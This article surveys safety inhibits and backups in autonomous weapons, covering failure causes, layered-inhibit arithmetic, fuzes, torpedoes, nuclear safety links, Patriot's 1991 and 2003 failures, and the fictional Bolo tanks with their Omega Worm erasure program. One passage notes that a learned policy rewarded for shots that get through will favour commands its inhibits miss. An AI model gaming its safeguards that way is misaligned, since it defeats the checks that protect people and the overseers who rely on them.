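# Software Inhibits and Backup Systems in Autonomous Weapons

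## Why armed machines misbehave, and the kinds of defence

The United States Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target means to use force against it. Guns that defend ships against missiles can fit the definition, and so can munitions that circle over an area until a target appears. Because a person doesn't control every action, a fault can make such a weapon fire before anyone notices the problem. Engineers try to prevent this with devices that block dangerous actions and spare systems that take over from broken ones. Both need regular inspection and repair, or they deteriorate along with the machine they protect.

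The basic device is the inhibit, a mechanism or piece of code that blocks an action until a stated condition holds. A rifle's safety catch is an inhibit, and so is a line of code that keeps a gun's firing circuit open while the barrel points at the ship's own mast. An inhibit can only block actions, so it does not pick targets or improve accuracy.

People who write about armed machines sometimes call a bad action "irrational" or say that a machine is "going rogue". These terms are acceptable if they mean only that the machine acted against the purpose its builders gave it. In this sense, a lift that opens its doors between floors behaves irrationally, even though it has no mind.

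### Five causes

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. Its list of possible causes includes human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy tampering with the supply chain. Five broader categories are more useful for choosing a defence: design error, bad input, wear, damage, and a learned policy that pursues the wrong goal.

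An imaginary gun on the deck of a frigate, built to shoot down anti-ship missiles, helps show the differences. A missile flying low over the sea may leave the crew a minute or less to respond, so the gun fires by itself once they have switched it on. The frigate also has a helicopter, which comes and goes while the gun is active.

A design error is in the gun from the day it leaves the factory. For example, a programmer might treat compass bearings as ordinary numbers and forget that 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. The gun then tracks well except across due north, where the software computes a difference of 358 degrees and swings the barrel the long way round, over the ship. Every gun of the type has the same flaw, and a mechanic who compares one with its drawings will find no fault, because nothing has broken.

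Bad input means that the gun works properly but its data are wrong. For example, the radar may pick up a flock of gulls that the software classes as a missile, or a crew member may set yesterday's code on the helicopter's transponder (the radio that identifies it as friendly). Much of the Department's list falls into this category: degraded communications, jamming, decoys, and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals). Bad input is worse when an enemy causes it than when it happens by chance, because an enemy who has found a signal that fools the gun can send it repeatedly.

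Wear acts more slowly, as contacts corrode, springs weaken, and an angle sensor drifts by a fraction of a degree each month. Software left running for weeks can fill its memory or accumulate small errors. The maintenance regime limits wear through the inspections, restarts, repairs and updates that keep a machine and its safeguards in the state their designers assumed. A weapon's surroundings also change, and the Department of Defense requires the military services to monitor for changes in its design or operating environment that make new tests necessary.

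Damage is sudden and local. A fragment that enters the gun mount cuts the cables in its path, which may include both the main controller's and the backup's if they run through the same duct. Damage also tends to come when the crew most needs the gun.

The remaining cause is a learned policy. A policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, and a computer learns one by adjusting many numbers until the resulting behaviour scores well over many practice runs. Suppose the frigate's gun is scored on the share of simulated missiles it destroys, and the simulator never includes a fast friendly aircraft. A policy of shooting at anything fast would get a perfect score. At sea, it would also shoot accurately at the first friendly jet, with every component working. This resembles a design error, because people made a mistake in choosing the score or the practice runs. But there is no faulty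 line of code to find and correct, and more good results from the same simulator would only raise confidence in a bad policy.

Sorting failures by cause matters because a defence against one cause can be useless against another. A second angle sensor helps when the first has worn out, but if a program fails at due north, running a second copy doesn't help because it computes the same wrong answer at the same time.

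### Backups, monitors and what to do after a fault

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job. The two copies of the faulty program are redundant in this sense, so redundancy alone does not guarantee protection against a fault. A stand-alone backup is a redundant system with its own power, sensors or code, so a fault in the main system does not necessarily affect it. On the frigate, it might be a metal cam on the gun's turntable that opens the firing circuit whenever the barrel crosses the arc over the flight deck. The cam uses no radar data or software, so neither a false echo nor the error at due north affects it. However, it is crude, and also stops the gun from shooting at a missile that comes in over the flight deck.

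Run-time assurance applies the same idea to software. A simple program, short enough for people to check thoroughly, monitors a complex controller during operation and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. This is appealing when the controller is a learned policy, because the people who check the monitor need to understand only the limits, not the policy. The limits themselves can be hard to state. "Never depress the barrel below two degrees over the deck" is easy to program and check, but "Never fire at a friend" is hard to program and check because the monitor has to rely on sensors to identify friends, and these may be the same sensors that gave the controller bad data.

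After a safeguard acts or a part fails, designers may have the machine enter a fail-safe state, which is one they think harmless: stopped, disarmed or destroyed. A fail-operational design instead keeps working after a fault. Stopping is harmless for an armed robot in a storeroom, but if the frigate's gun stops while a missile is approaching, the ship may be lost.

Aircraft and missiles cannot simply stop in mid-air, so designers may give them a flight termination system, a separate device that ends the flight on command or when a set condition is met. Unmanned machines can also lose their communication link to the operator, which is known as lost link. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the machine will circle, return, land or carry on if that happens. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the intended time and area either end the engagement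 or get more input from an operator. Without a link, such a weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

### Two opposite errors

The frigate's gun can fire at the returning helicopter. This is an unintended engagement, in which a weapon fires at something, or at a time, that its operators did not intend. The gun can also fail through a wrongful block, in which one of its safeguards stops a shot that the operators wanted and the rules allowed, such as a shot at an incoming missile.

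The glossary of the Department of Defense directive defines unintended engagements and counts unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things around the target, among them. It has no entry for wrongful blocks, but the directive addresses the idea when it explains what minimising failure means. Unintended engagements must be reduced to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

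The wiring determines which of these errors a broken inhibit will cause. If the firing circuit can close only with power from the inhibit, a cut wire leaves the gun unable to fire. If the inhibit needs power to hold the circuit open, the same cut wire removes the block, so the gun can fire. Designers who fear stray shots more will choose the first arrangement, and much of the battle damage the gun later suffers will then cause wrongful blocks.

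The errors also differ in how soon people notice them. A crew notices a wrongful block at once, because the gun does not fire when they want it to. An inhibit stuck in the permitting position has no visible effect until a bad command arrives. Crews are therefore regularly frustrated by an inhibit but rarely see it stop a bad command. Some will be tempted to bypass it, which leaves it unable to stop any.

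### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the gun has three inhibits, each able to tell the helicopter from a missile in a different way. A speed check blocks the shot unless the object is closing faster than any helicopter flies. A transponder check blocks it if a friendly reply comes from the object's position. A position check blocks it if the object is where the helicopter's pilot reports being. The inhibits are in series, so the gun fires only if all three permit it.

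Suppose each of three inhibits fails on one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when it should block. (The figures here are illustrative, not measurements of any weapon.) If the failures are independent, meaning that one inhibit's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all three fail on the same demand is one in a billion.

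But all three inhibits take the object's range and bearing from the same radar processor. Suppose the processor swaps the labels of two tracks, so that the gun aims at the helicopter while the inhibits examine data on the missile. The missile's speed is high, no friendly reply comes from its position, and the helicopter's pilot reports being somewhere else. All three inhibits permit the shot, even though each has worked as designed. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared mistake defeats several safeguards at once.

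Say that a tenth of each inhibit's failures come from causes like this one, which strike all three together. A tenth of one in 1,000 is one in 10,000, and that is now roughly the chance that a bad command gets through. The failures that remain independent add less than one in a billion. In symbols, if *p* is the failure rate of one inhibit, *n* the number of inhibits and β the shared fraction (reliability engineers call it the beta factor), the chance that all of them fail together is approximately

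β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The number of inhibits appears only in the second term. With β at a tenth, one inhibit lets through 10 bad commands in 10,000, two let through 1.008, and three let through 1.000. A fourth makes no measurable difference. The designers expected one bad command in a billion to get through, but the actual rate is 100,000 times higher, though still a tenth of the rate with a single inhibit. To reach about two in a billion, they would have to reduce β to one in a million.

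Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion by trial. By a common statistical rule of thumb, testers who want to be 95% confident of a failure rate need about three divided by that rate in trials without a failure. That means 3,000 trials for each inhibit alone, which might be feasible at a test range, and 3 billion for the set of three. The claim therefore rests on an argument that the failures are independent. That argument fails for identical copies of one program, because a design error in one is in all of them. Having separate teams write the programs reduces the fraction of errors they share, but an experiment in the 1980s found that separately written programs still failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

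Even the one-in-1,000 figure is an average over some collection of bad commands, so it is less reliable when an enemy searches for inputs that get past the inhibits. Training can have a similar effect without an enemy. If a learned policy trains with the inhibits in place and is rewarded for shots that get through, it will tend to favour commands that the inhibits miss.

Maintenance affects the same number. If an inhibit fails silently once in 100,000 hours on average and the crew tests it every 200 hours, a fault goes undetected for about 100 hours, and the inhibit is out of order about 0.1% of the time. Testing every 2,000 hours instead raises that to about 1%. Three such inhibits are then all out of order together a thousand times as often, even if their faults are independent. If the crew tests all three on the same day, they are all most likely to be out of order at the same time, just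 before the next test. This makes the chance of a triple fault twice the product of their average probabilities.

Each inhibit in the series can also block a valid command. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of valid commands, 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, get through, and the gun loses 3% of its valid shots. If damage from an attack raises the figure to 10% for each inhibit, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, get through, and the gun fails to fire on 27% of valid commands while the attack is still under way.

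This calculation also assumes that the inhibits fail independently, but here shared causes of failure reduce the loss. If a single cut cable accounts for the whole 10%, the three inhibits always block together, and the gun loses 10% of its valid shots instead of 27%.

### Voting

The designers could use two-out-of-three voting, so that the gun fires if at least two of the three inhibits permit it. This makes sense only where all three check the same thing, as they do here, where each checks whether the target is a missile or a helicopter. It would be reckless to let the gun fire because a speed check and a barrel-elevation check permit it when the only check for friendly forces does not.

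Under voting, a bad command gets through only if two of the three inhibits fail on the same demand. Each of the three possible pairs has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing together, so voting lets through about 3 bad commands in a million. Likewise, voting blocks a valid command only if two inhibits are mistaken. If each is mistaken 1% of the time, this happens to about 3 valid commands in 10,000. The table compares voting with a single inhibit, the series, and a gun that fires if any one of its three inhibits permits it. The columns for valid commands assume that wrongful blocks are independent.

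| Arrangement | Bad commands let through, failures independent | Bad commands let through, a tenth of failures shared | Valid commands blocked, gun intact (1% each) | Valid commands blocked, gun damaged (10% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inhibit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| All three must permit | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 27% |
| Two of three must permit | 3 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
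| Any one of three may permit | 3 in 1,000 | 2.8 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If failures are independent, the series lets through 3,000 times fewer bad commands than voting does, and a designer who most fears a stray shot would gladly accept more wrongful blocks in exchange. If a tenth of failures are shared, that advantage nearly disappears, with the series letting through 1.00 bad commands in 10,000 and voting 1.02. The series still blocks about a hundred times as many valid commands as voting while the gun is intact, and nearly ten times as many once it is damaged. If a tenth of the wrongful blocks also have shared causes, the share of valid commands that voting blocks rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, which is still less than a twentieth of the share the series blocks.

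Voting also handles a failed component better. If one inhibit sticks at "block", a gun with its inhibits wired in series cannot fire until someone repairs it, whereas a gun that uses voting can still fire if both remaining inhibits allow it. However, every command passes through the component that counts the votes, and if that component sticks in the firing position, the three inhibits can no longer stop the gun from firing.

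None of these arrangements is best for every weapon. If a gun receives 10,000 valid commands and ten bad ones in its working life, and a tenth of the failures to block are shared, a series arrangement loses about 300 valid shots and leaves about one chance in 1,000 of ever firing on a bad command. Voting loses about three valid shots, at practically the same risk. A weapon that almost never receives a valid command would lose almost no valid shots in series, and if a stray shot would be a catastrophe, even a slight gain in safety may be worth having.

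### Fiction: the Bolo tanks

The Bolos are giant self-aware tanks in a series of science-fiction stories that Keith Laumer began in 1960 and David Weber and others continued. The stories illustrate the whole trade-off clearly, though they are not evidence about real weapons.

In Weber's *Miles to Go* (1995), the first self-aware Bolo tanks have crude, "bloodthirsty" personalities, and people fear them. Designers therefore restrict them with inhibitory software and allow them full awareness only in battle. These restrictions reduce the tanks' abilities and make ageing Bolos "more likely, not less, to go rogue". Fighting is the only thing an old Bolo can do on its own initiative, so if a decaying system or corrupted file activates that initiative, the tank may attack its own side.

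Weber's mock-scholarly appendix, *A Brief Technical History of the Bolo*, also from 1995, recounts the removal of what it calls "inhibitory software features". Some models have duplicate command centres to protect against battle damage. After forty years of experience with one autonomous model, the designers drop most of the restrictions, but keep a core override in case damage makes a tank "rogue" or poor maintenance makes it "senile". In the Baen text of the story, "redundant, stand-alone backup systems" have made irrational behaviour virtually impossible.

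The final safeguard is an erasure program, nicknamed the Omega Worm, which wipes the mind of any Bolo that disobeys a direct order from its properly identified commander. The program destroys Nike, an experimental tank in sound condition, when she refuses to obey an officer who is a traitor. Its designers had taken disobedience as a sign of madness, and after her death they revise the conditions that trigger it.

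## Fuzes, torpedoes and nuclear warheads: physical locks on a weapon

Designers put inhibits on weapons long before weapons had computers. The early inhibits were pins, springs and metal plates, and most of the weapons that used them acted only once, so the problem was simpler than that of the frigate's gun. The United States has also published unusually explicit safety limits on how often a fuze may arm by accident and how likely a nuclear warhead may be to explode in a crash.

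### Two locks on a fuze

A fuze is the part of a shell, bomb or missile that sets off the main explosive. It has to be harmless in the depot and in the gun, then become dangerous once the munition is well clear of the people who fired it, a change called arming. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) describes a common arrangement in which a metal barrier separates a small, sensitive detonator from the less sensitive explosive further along. If a knock or a stray current sets off the detonator, the barrier keeps the blast from reaching the other explosive. Arming the fuze moves the barrier out of the way.

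*Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) recounts that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that their warheads tended to go off accidentally. Fuzes of the Second World War introduced the rule that American designers still follow under the military standard MIL-STD-1316. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself, and different "environments" must release them. An environment is a physical condition that the fuze can sense, such as acceleration or spin.

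When a gun fires an artillery shell, the shell accelerates so violently that a small weight inside the fuze lags behind, compresses a spring and releases one catch. Grooves in the barrel also make the shell spin, which throws a second catch outward. The barrier can move only after both catches have released. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a hard jolt but no spin, so it stays locked. Two catches that both respond to a jolt would not be independent, because one fall could release them together. Velocity and acceleration don't count as different environments either, since a munition cannot gain one without the other.

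Under the principle given in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a fuze may arm only as a result of sensing conditions that occur during and after launch, and other processes in the munition must not control its safety features. A message telling the fuze that the launch has happened is therefore not enough to arm it. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a test for fuze engineers, includes a missile whose guidance computer confirms to the fuze that it has accelerated at ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds. The quiz treats this as an invalid arming environment, even though the acceleration itself would be hard to produce by accident.

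Fuze engineers are just as strict about software. To estimate the chance of an accident, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine to cause it, and give each failure a probability. According to Redington, Army guidance sets the probability of software failure at around 100%, so the mechanical and electrical features must meet the safety limit on their own.

*MIL-STD-1316E* allows no more than one fuze in a million to arm or explode before someone intentionally starts the arming sequence. *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017) has since replaced that edition. Redington gives the same figure, along with limits for the seconds after launch. No more than one fuze in 10,000 may arm before the munition leaves its tube, and no more than one in 1,000 before it reaches a safe distance. No more than one in a million may explode in the tube.

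The reliability requirement for a fuze is much looser than the safety requirement. Fowler puts it at up to 0.995, which permits about 5,000 failures in a million. A designer working to both figures may therefore accept thousands of duds to avoid one fuze that arms in storage. Duds are more tolerable because a gun crew with a dud shell can fire another.

### Torpedoes that come back

A fuze that arms after a set distance protects the people who fired the weapon only if the weapon keeps moving away from them, and a torpedo can turn back toward them.

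In October 1944 the American submarine USS *Tang* was attacking Japanese convoys in the Formosa Strait, between Taiwan and mainland China. The Bureau of Ships' *Submarine Report* (1949), a Navy study of wartime damage, reconstructs her last attack from survivors' accounts. On the night of the 24th (other Navy histories give the 25th), she had two torpedoes left and a crippled transport still to sink. Her crew stopped out of reach of the escorts and spent about an hour pulling the torpedoes partly out of their tubes, inspecting the gyroscopes and checking that the steering moved freely.

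The first torpedo ran straight towards the transport, but the last one turned sharply left as soon as it was fired, broke the surface and came round in a tight circle. *Tang* went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo hit her near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. Seventy-eight men died, according to USSVI, an association of American submarine veterans. Nine survived as prisoners of the Japanese: three from the bridge, an officer who got out of the flooded conning tower, and five who escaped from the wreck on the seabed.

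The torpedo had an inhibit that worked. A small propeller in the warhead turned as the torpedo moved through the water and armed the exploder after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. When the torpedo struck *Tang*, it had been live for eight seconds and had run about 330 yards at its rated speed. An arming run of 400 yards would probably have made the hit a dud, and it would not have hindered *Tang*'s attacks that night, because she fired all her shots from 600 yards or more. But a torpedo on a wide enough circle would still have armed before it hit her, because the propeller measures the length of the path, which matches the distance from the submarine only if the torpedo goes straight.

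Maintenance did not help either, since the steering had moved freely an hour earlier. The Bureau of Ships found evidence that another submarine, *Tullibee*, had sunk the same way seven months before. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* acknowledges that engineers never completely fixed the tendency of an older torpedo, the Mark 14, to run in circles.

The later remedy was to measure turning as well as distance. According to NOVA, a torpedo steers by a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps pointing the same way when the torpedo turns. The angle between the two therefore shows how far the torpedo has turned. The patent *Gyroscopic apparatus for torpedoes*, from the early 1920s, already listed among its aims an automatic stop for a torpedo whose steering goes wrong. In the post-war Mark 37 torpedo, electrical contacts in the gyroscope close and shut the torpedo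 off once it has turned 165 to 175 degrees from its firing course. The Navy's specification for the gyroscope, *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, applies this limit to turns in either direction.

This rules out any shot that needs the torpedo to turn almost right round on its way out, such as one from a bow tube at a ship directly astern. The protection also ends when the torpedo "enables", or starts its attack phase. The contacts withdraw at that point because a homing torpedo must be free to circle while it searches for its target. Another weakness is that the contacts sit inside the gyroscope that steers the torpedo. They stop the torpedo if the rudder jams, because the gyroscope still registers the turn, but if the gyroscope itself drifts round with the torpedo, the steering fails and the contacts never close.

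Homing torpedoes also need a minimum run because the noise of the submarine that fires them can attract them. The wartime Mark 27 followed a preset course to a point where its listening sonar switched on, according to Weapons and Warfare. Before that point, it could not home on either its own submarine or an enemy. Because the Mark 27 was a purely defensive weapon, an enemy ship inside the minimum run might be the one the crew most needed to hit.

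A depth limit involves a similar tradeoff. If a torpedo meant for surface ships cannot dive below a set depth, it cannot hit the submarine that fired it below that depth, or any enemy submarine there. A ceiling on a torpedo meant for submarines protects friendly ships overhead but also prevents the torpedo from hitting a target that comes up near the surface. According to NavWeaps, the designers of the Mark 35 torpedo took a milder approach and hung its sonar so that the beam always stayed horizontal, which made it less likely to detect things on the surface or the seabed. They also added an anti-circular device because of wartime experience.

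### Always and never

For nuclear weapons, engineers call the trade-off the always/never problem. The weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it, and must never go off otherwise. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by Sandia National Laboratories engineer Weaver, describes how the two demands clashed in the late 1950s. Sandia's engineers wanted an extra sensing switch on missile warheads, and the Army objected that it would reduce reliability.

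Crews kept the nuclear material in early American nuclear bombs separate until shortly before use, to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Later warheads had the material sealed inside and relied on switches for this protection. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two of these weapons broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down under its parachute, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a switch, was still set to "safe". Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later called it "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", and pointed out that short circuits and human error had put such switches in the wrong position on other flights.

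Goldsboro also exposed a limit of the fuze designers' method. A bomb falls from a disintegrating aircraft in much the same way as when a crew drops it on purpose. Sensors for height and acceleration can establish that the bomb has left the aircraft, but not whether anyone meant to release it.

In 1968 Carl Walske, the assistant to the Secretary of Defense for atomic energy, set two limits that are still essentially in force. Both apply before the weapon receives its first arming signal:

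- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million for each accident.

Before 1968, agencies disagreed about whether a stated risk was for one weapon or all of them, and for a year or a lifetime. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time, so a risk of one in a billion per weapon comes to about one in 33,000 for the whole stockpile. The other limit applies once an accident has happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

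There had been too few accidents to show that a weapon met these limits, and the next one might be of a different kind. Sandia's safety engineers therefore began to burn and break components, and displayed the results to officials in what they called the "burned board room". Circuit boards had melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could end up touching. The engineers concluded that they could arrange for the parts to fail in a safe order, even though they could not predict what a fire would do to every part.

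Their scheme puts the components needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. Energy can get through only by way of a strong link, a switch that the Nuclear Weapon Archive compares to a drawbridge over a moat. The switch blocks that energy unless it receives a particular complex pattern of signals that a short circuit or a lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks it permanently in the blocking position.

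No strong link can survive every fire, so designers add a weak link inside the barrier. The weak link is a component the weapon needs to detonate, and it fails permanently under less heat than the strong link and barrier can withstand. A fire therefore disables the weapon before it breaches the barrier. Engineers don't have to know how a particular fire will develop, provided the weak link always fails first, and they can test that order on real parts. Weaver describes several of these safety systems nested inside one another, each largely independent.

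The military adopted the scheme slowly. In 1990, more than twenty years after the engineers first recommended it, only half of the stockpile had it. *Nuclear weapon safety* reports a panel's conclusion that the military would have to modify or retire most of the stockpile to meet modern criteria.

Upkeep has also been a problem, partly because knowledge of the original designs faded. American laboratories stopped designing new warheads in the early 1990s. When work began on a refurbished one, the W76-1, in the mid-2000s, new engineers had to track down the reasons for old safety choices. In 2008, a maintenance crew checking a faulty sensor reading at a missile silo in Wyoming found that a fire had burned the missile's cables five days earlier without anyone knowing. The warhead was undamaged, but the features that keep a warhead safe in a fire do not alert anyone to the fire.

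### Codes

A fire or crash might set off a nuclear weapon, but a crew might also arm one without orders, or a thief might try to. A separate Department of Defense standard requires measures against deliberate arming or launch, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.

A use-authorisation code prevents the people who hold a weapon from arming it until a higher authority sends them the code. The American military enters the code through a device called a permissive action link. The code has to be unknown to whoever has the weapon, and it does not protect against accidents such as fires. Strong links are designed for those accidents, so the signal pattern that opens one has to be unlike anything an accident produces, but a crew who know how to operate the weapon can still get past it.

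Codes also add a way for a weapon to fail the "always" requirement. If an attack cuts communications before the code arrives, a working weapon stays locked even though its crew is loyal. The forces of launch cannot unlock it, because unlocking requires permission from someone far away.

### Machines that must act again

In all these weapons, damage or a fault is supposed to leave a dud. The planned fuze rules that Janow presented even required an electrically fired fuze to drain its own firing energy after a failure. Battle resilience requires the opposite, a fail-operational design that keeps working after damage. Armed forces can tolerate duds because they can fire another round from the magazine, whereas a lone gun guarding a ship may have no replacement.

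A lock that shuts permanently after one bad command, as a strong link does, is also a problem for a machine that acts repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that interference garbles one valid command in 1,000. A bomb that receives a single command has a 0.1% chance of becoming a dud, but a gun that receives 1,000 commands has only a 37% chance of still working at the end. If the lock reset after each bad command, the gun would lose only about one shot in 1,000, but each later bad command could also get through. If a lock fails on one bad command in a million and receives 100,000 of them over its service, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10%.

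Mines already raise some of these difficulties, since soldiers may need to walk past one safely, recover it and lay it again elsewhere. Janow lists new requirements for each of these steps, and new definitions to distinguish a "de-armed" fuze from a "sterilized" one. An ordinary fuze never has to close its locks again after launch, but anyone recovering a mine has to trust that its fuze has done so.

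The locks in a shell's fuze open in response to the acceleration and spin of firing. When a gun decides for itself whether to fire, no comparable force acts on it before the shot to distinguish a good command from a bad one. Its designers have to rely on signals and sensor readings, evidence of a kind that fuze reviewers refuse to accept. The gun's shells can still have excellent fuzes, but these only keep a shell from exploding too early, regardless of where the gun aimed it.

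One-way locks remain useful for the parts of a machine that act once, such as the warhead on a missile it carries. Designers can also treat the weapon and its carrier differently. An armed robot could have backups for its motors, brakes and radio, while its firing circuit shuts off at the first sign of damage and stays off until a technician has inspected it. After a hit, the robot could still drive home, but it could not protect itself or anyone else on the way.

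## Patriot in 1991 and 2003: a missed shot and two friendly aircraft shot down

Like the frigate's gun, an air-defence system has to decide from radar data whether to fire. In 1991, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

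A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They also expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in each place to avoid detection. In 1991, however, the Army put its Patriots in mostly permanent positions and used them against Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

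### A third of a second

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traces the missed shot to the way the computer kept time. When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would appear next and examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and the battery can fire. The range gate is therefore an inhibit that blocks shots at objects that do not move as a Scud would.

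The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. In binary, a tenth is an endless fraction, as a third is in decimals, so a computer with 24-bit registers has to cut it short. GAO's figures correspond to a loss of about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick, or roughly one part in a million. After 100 hours, the clock had ticked 3.6 million times:

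3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. GAO puts the shift in the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At 3,750 miles an hour, the lower speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50%, or 137 metres, which took about 20 hours.

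On 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery, which protected Dhahran's air base, had been running for more than 100 hours. It searched for an incoming Scud in the wrong place and did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

This was a wrongful block caused by a design error. The symptom resembled wear because it grew with use, but no part had worn out.

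A correct range gate would have allowed the battery to fire, but that might not have saved the soldiers. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute over how often Patriots stopped Scuds in that war.

### A restart with no schedule

Restarting the computer set its clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and lost at most four and a half minutes of cover a day. The six batteries around Dhahran could have restarted at different times.

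The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama learned of the problem on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Officials at the project office thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews ran their batteries for less than eight hours at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But they did not use the Israeli data to calculate when a Patriot would stop tracking Scuds, although the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts by 20% in eight hours, it shifts by 50% in 20 hours.

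On 21 February, the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without specifying a number of hours, and told them that new software was coming. Officials later told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours at the time of the attack, so it was last started on about the same day as this message. Restarting it once in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the Scud inside the gate.

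The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to wartime transport. Installing it required shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two, whereas a restart took almost no time and needed no new software.

Restarts were thus maintenance with no set interval. The project office had the data to calculate one but guessed wrongly about how crews used the system. The crews knew how long their systems had been running but not how long was safe. With Scuds arriving, they had good reason to leave the radar on, and a warning with no time limit gave them little reason to switch it off. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article about software in military accidents, blames the disconnect between the Army's users and the contractor, Raytheon. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long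 use.

### The automatic mode

Patriot has two operating modes: semi-automatic, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and many more chances to misidentify one. Hawley and his colleagues found that Patriot's software handled ambiguous cases badly, and when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

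Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to direct each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The Army was very pleased with the results. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble. Operators who watch a machine perform well for a long time tend to stop checking it, and they are slow to take over when it goes wrong. The Army went on to reduce both the experience and the training of its crews.

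### The Tornado

By 2003, Patriot crews also had to take into account identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station or aircraft sends a radio challenge and the transponder in a friendly aircraft replies with a code. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply may also be friendly, because its transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

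Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the minutes that followed.

The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

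The battery then sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Even so, the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. A procedure existed for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew had no reason to use it.

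The battery could challenge the Tornado only in Mode 4, because it had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Mode 1 might not have helped on this flight, however, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have stopped it from replying in either mode.

Patriot used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile. A valid reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. A single fault in the aircraft therefore helped to cause the false alarm and removed the main check on it.

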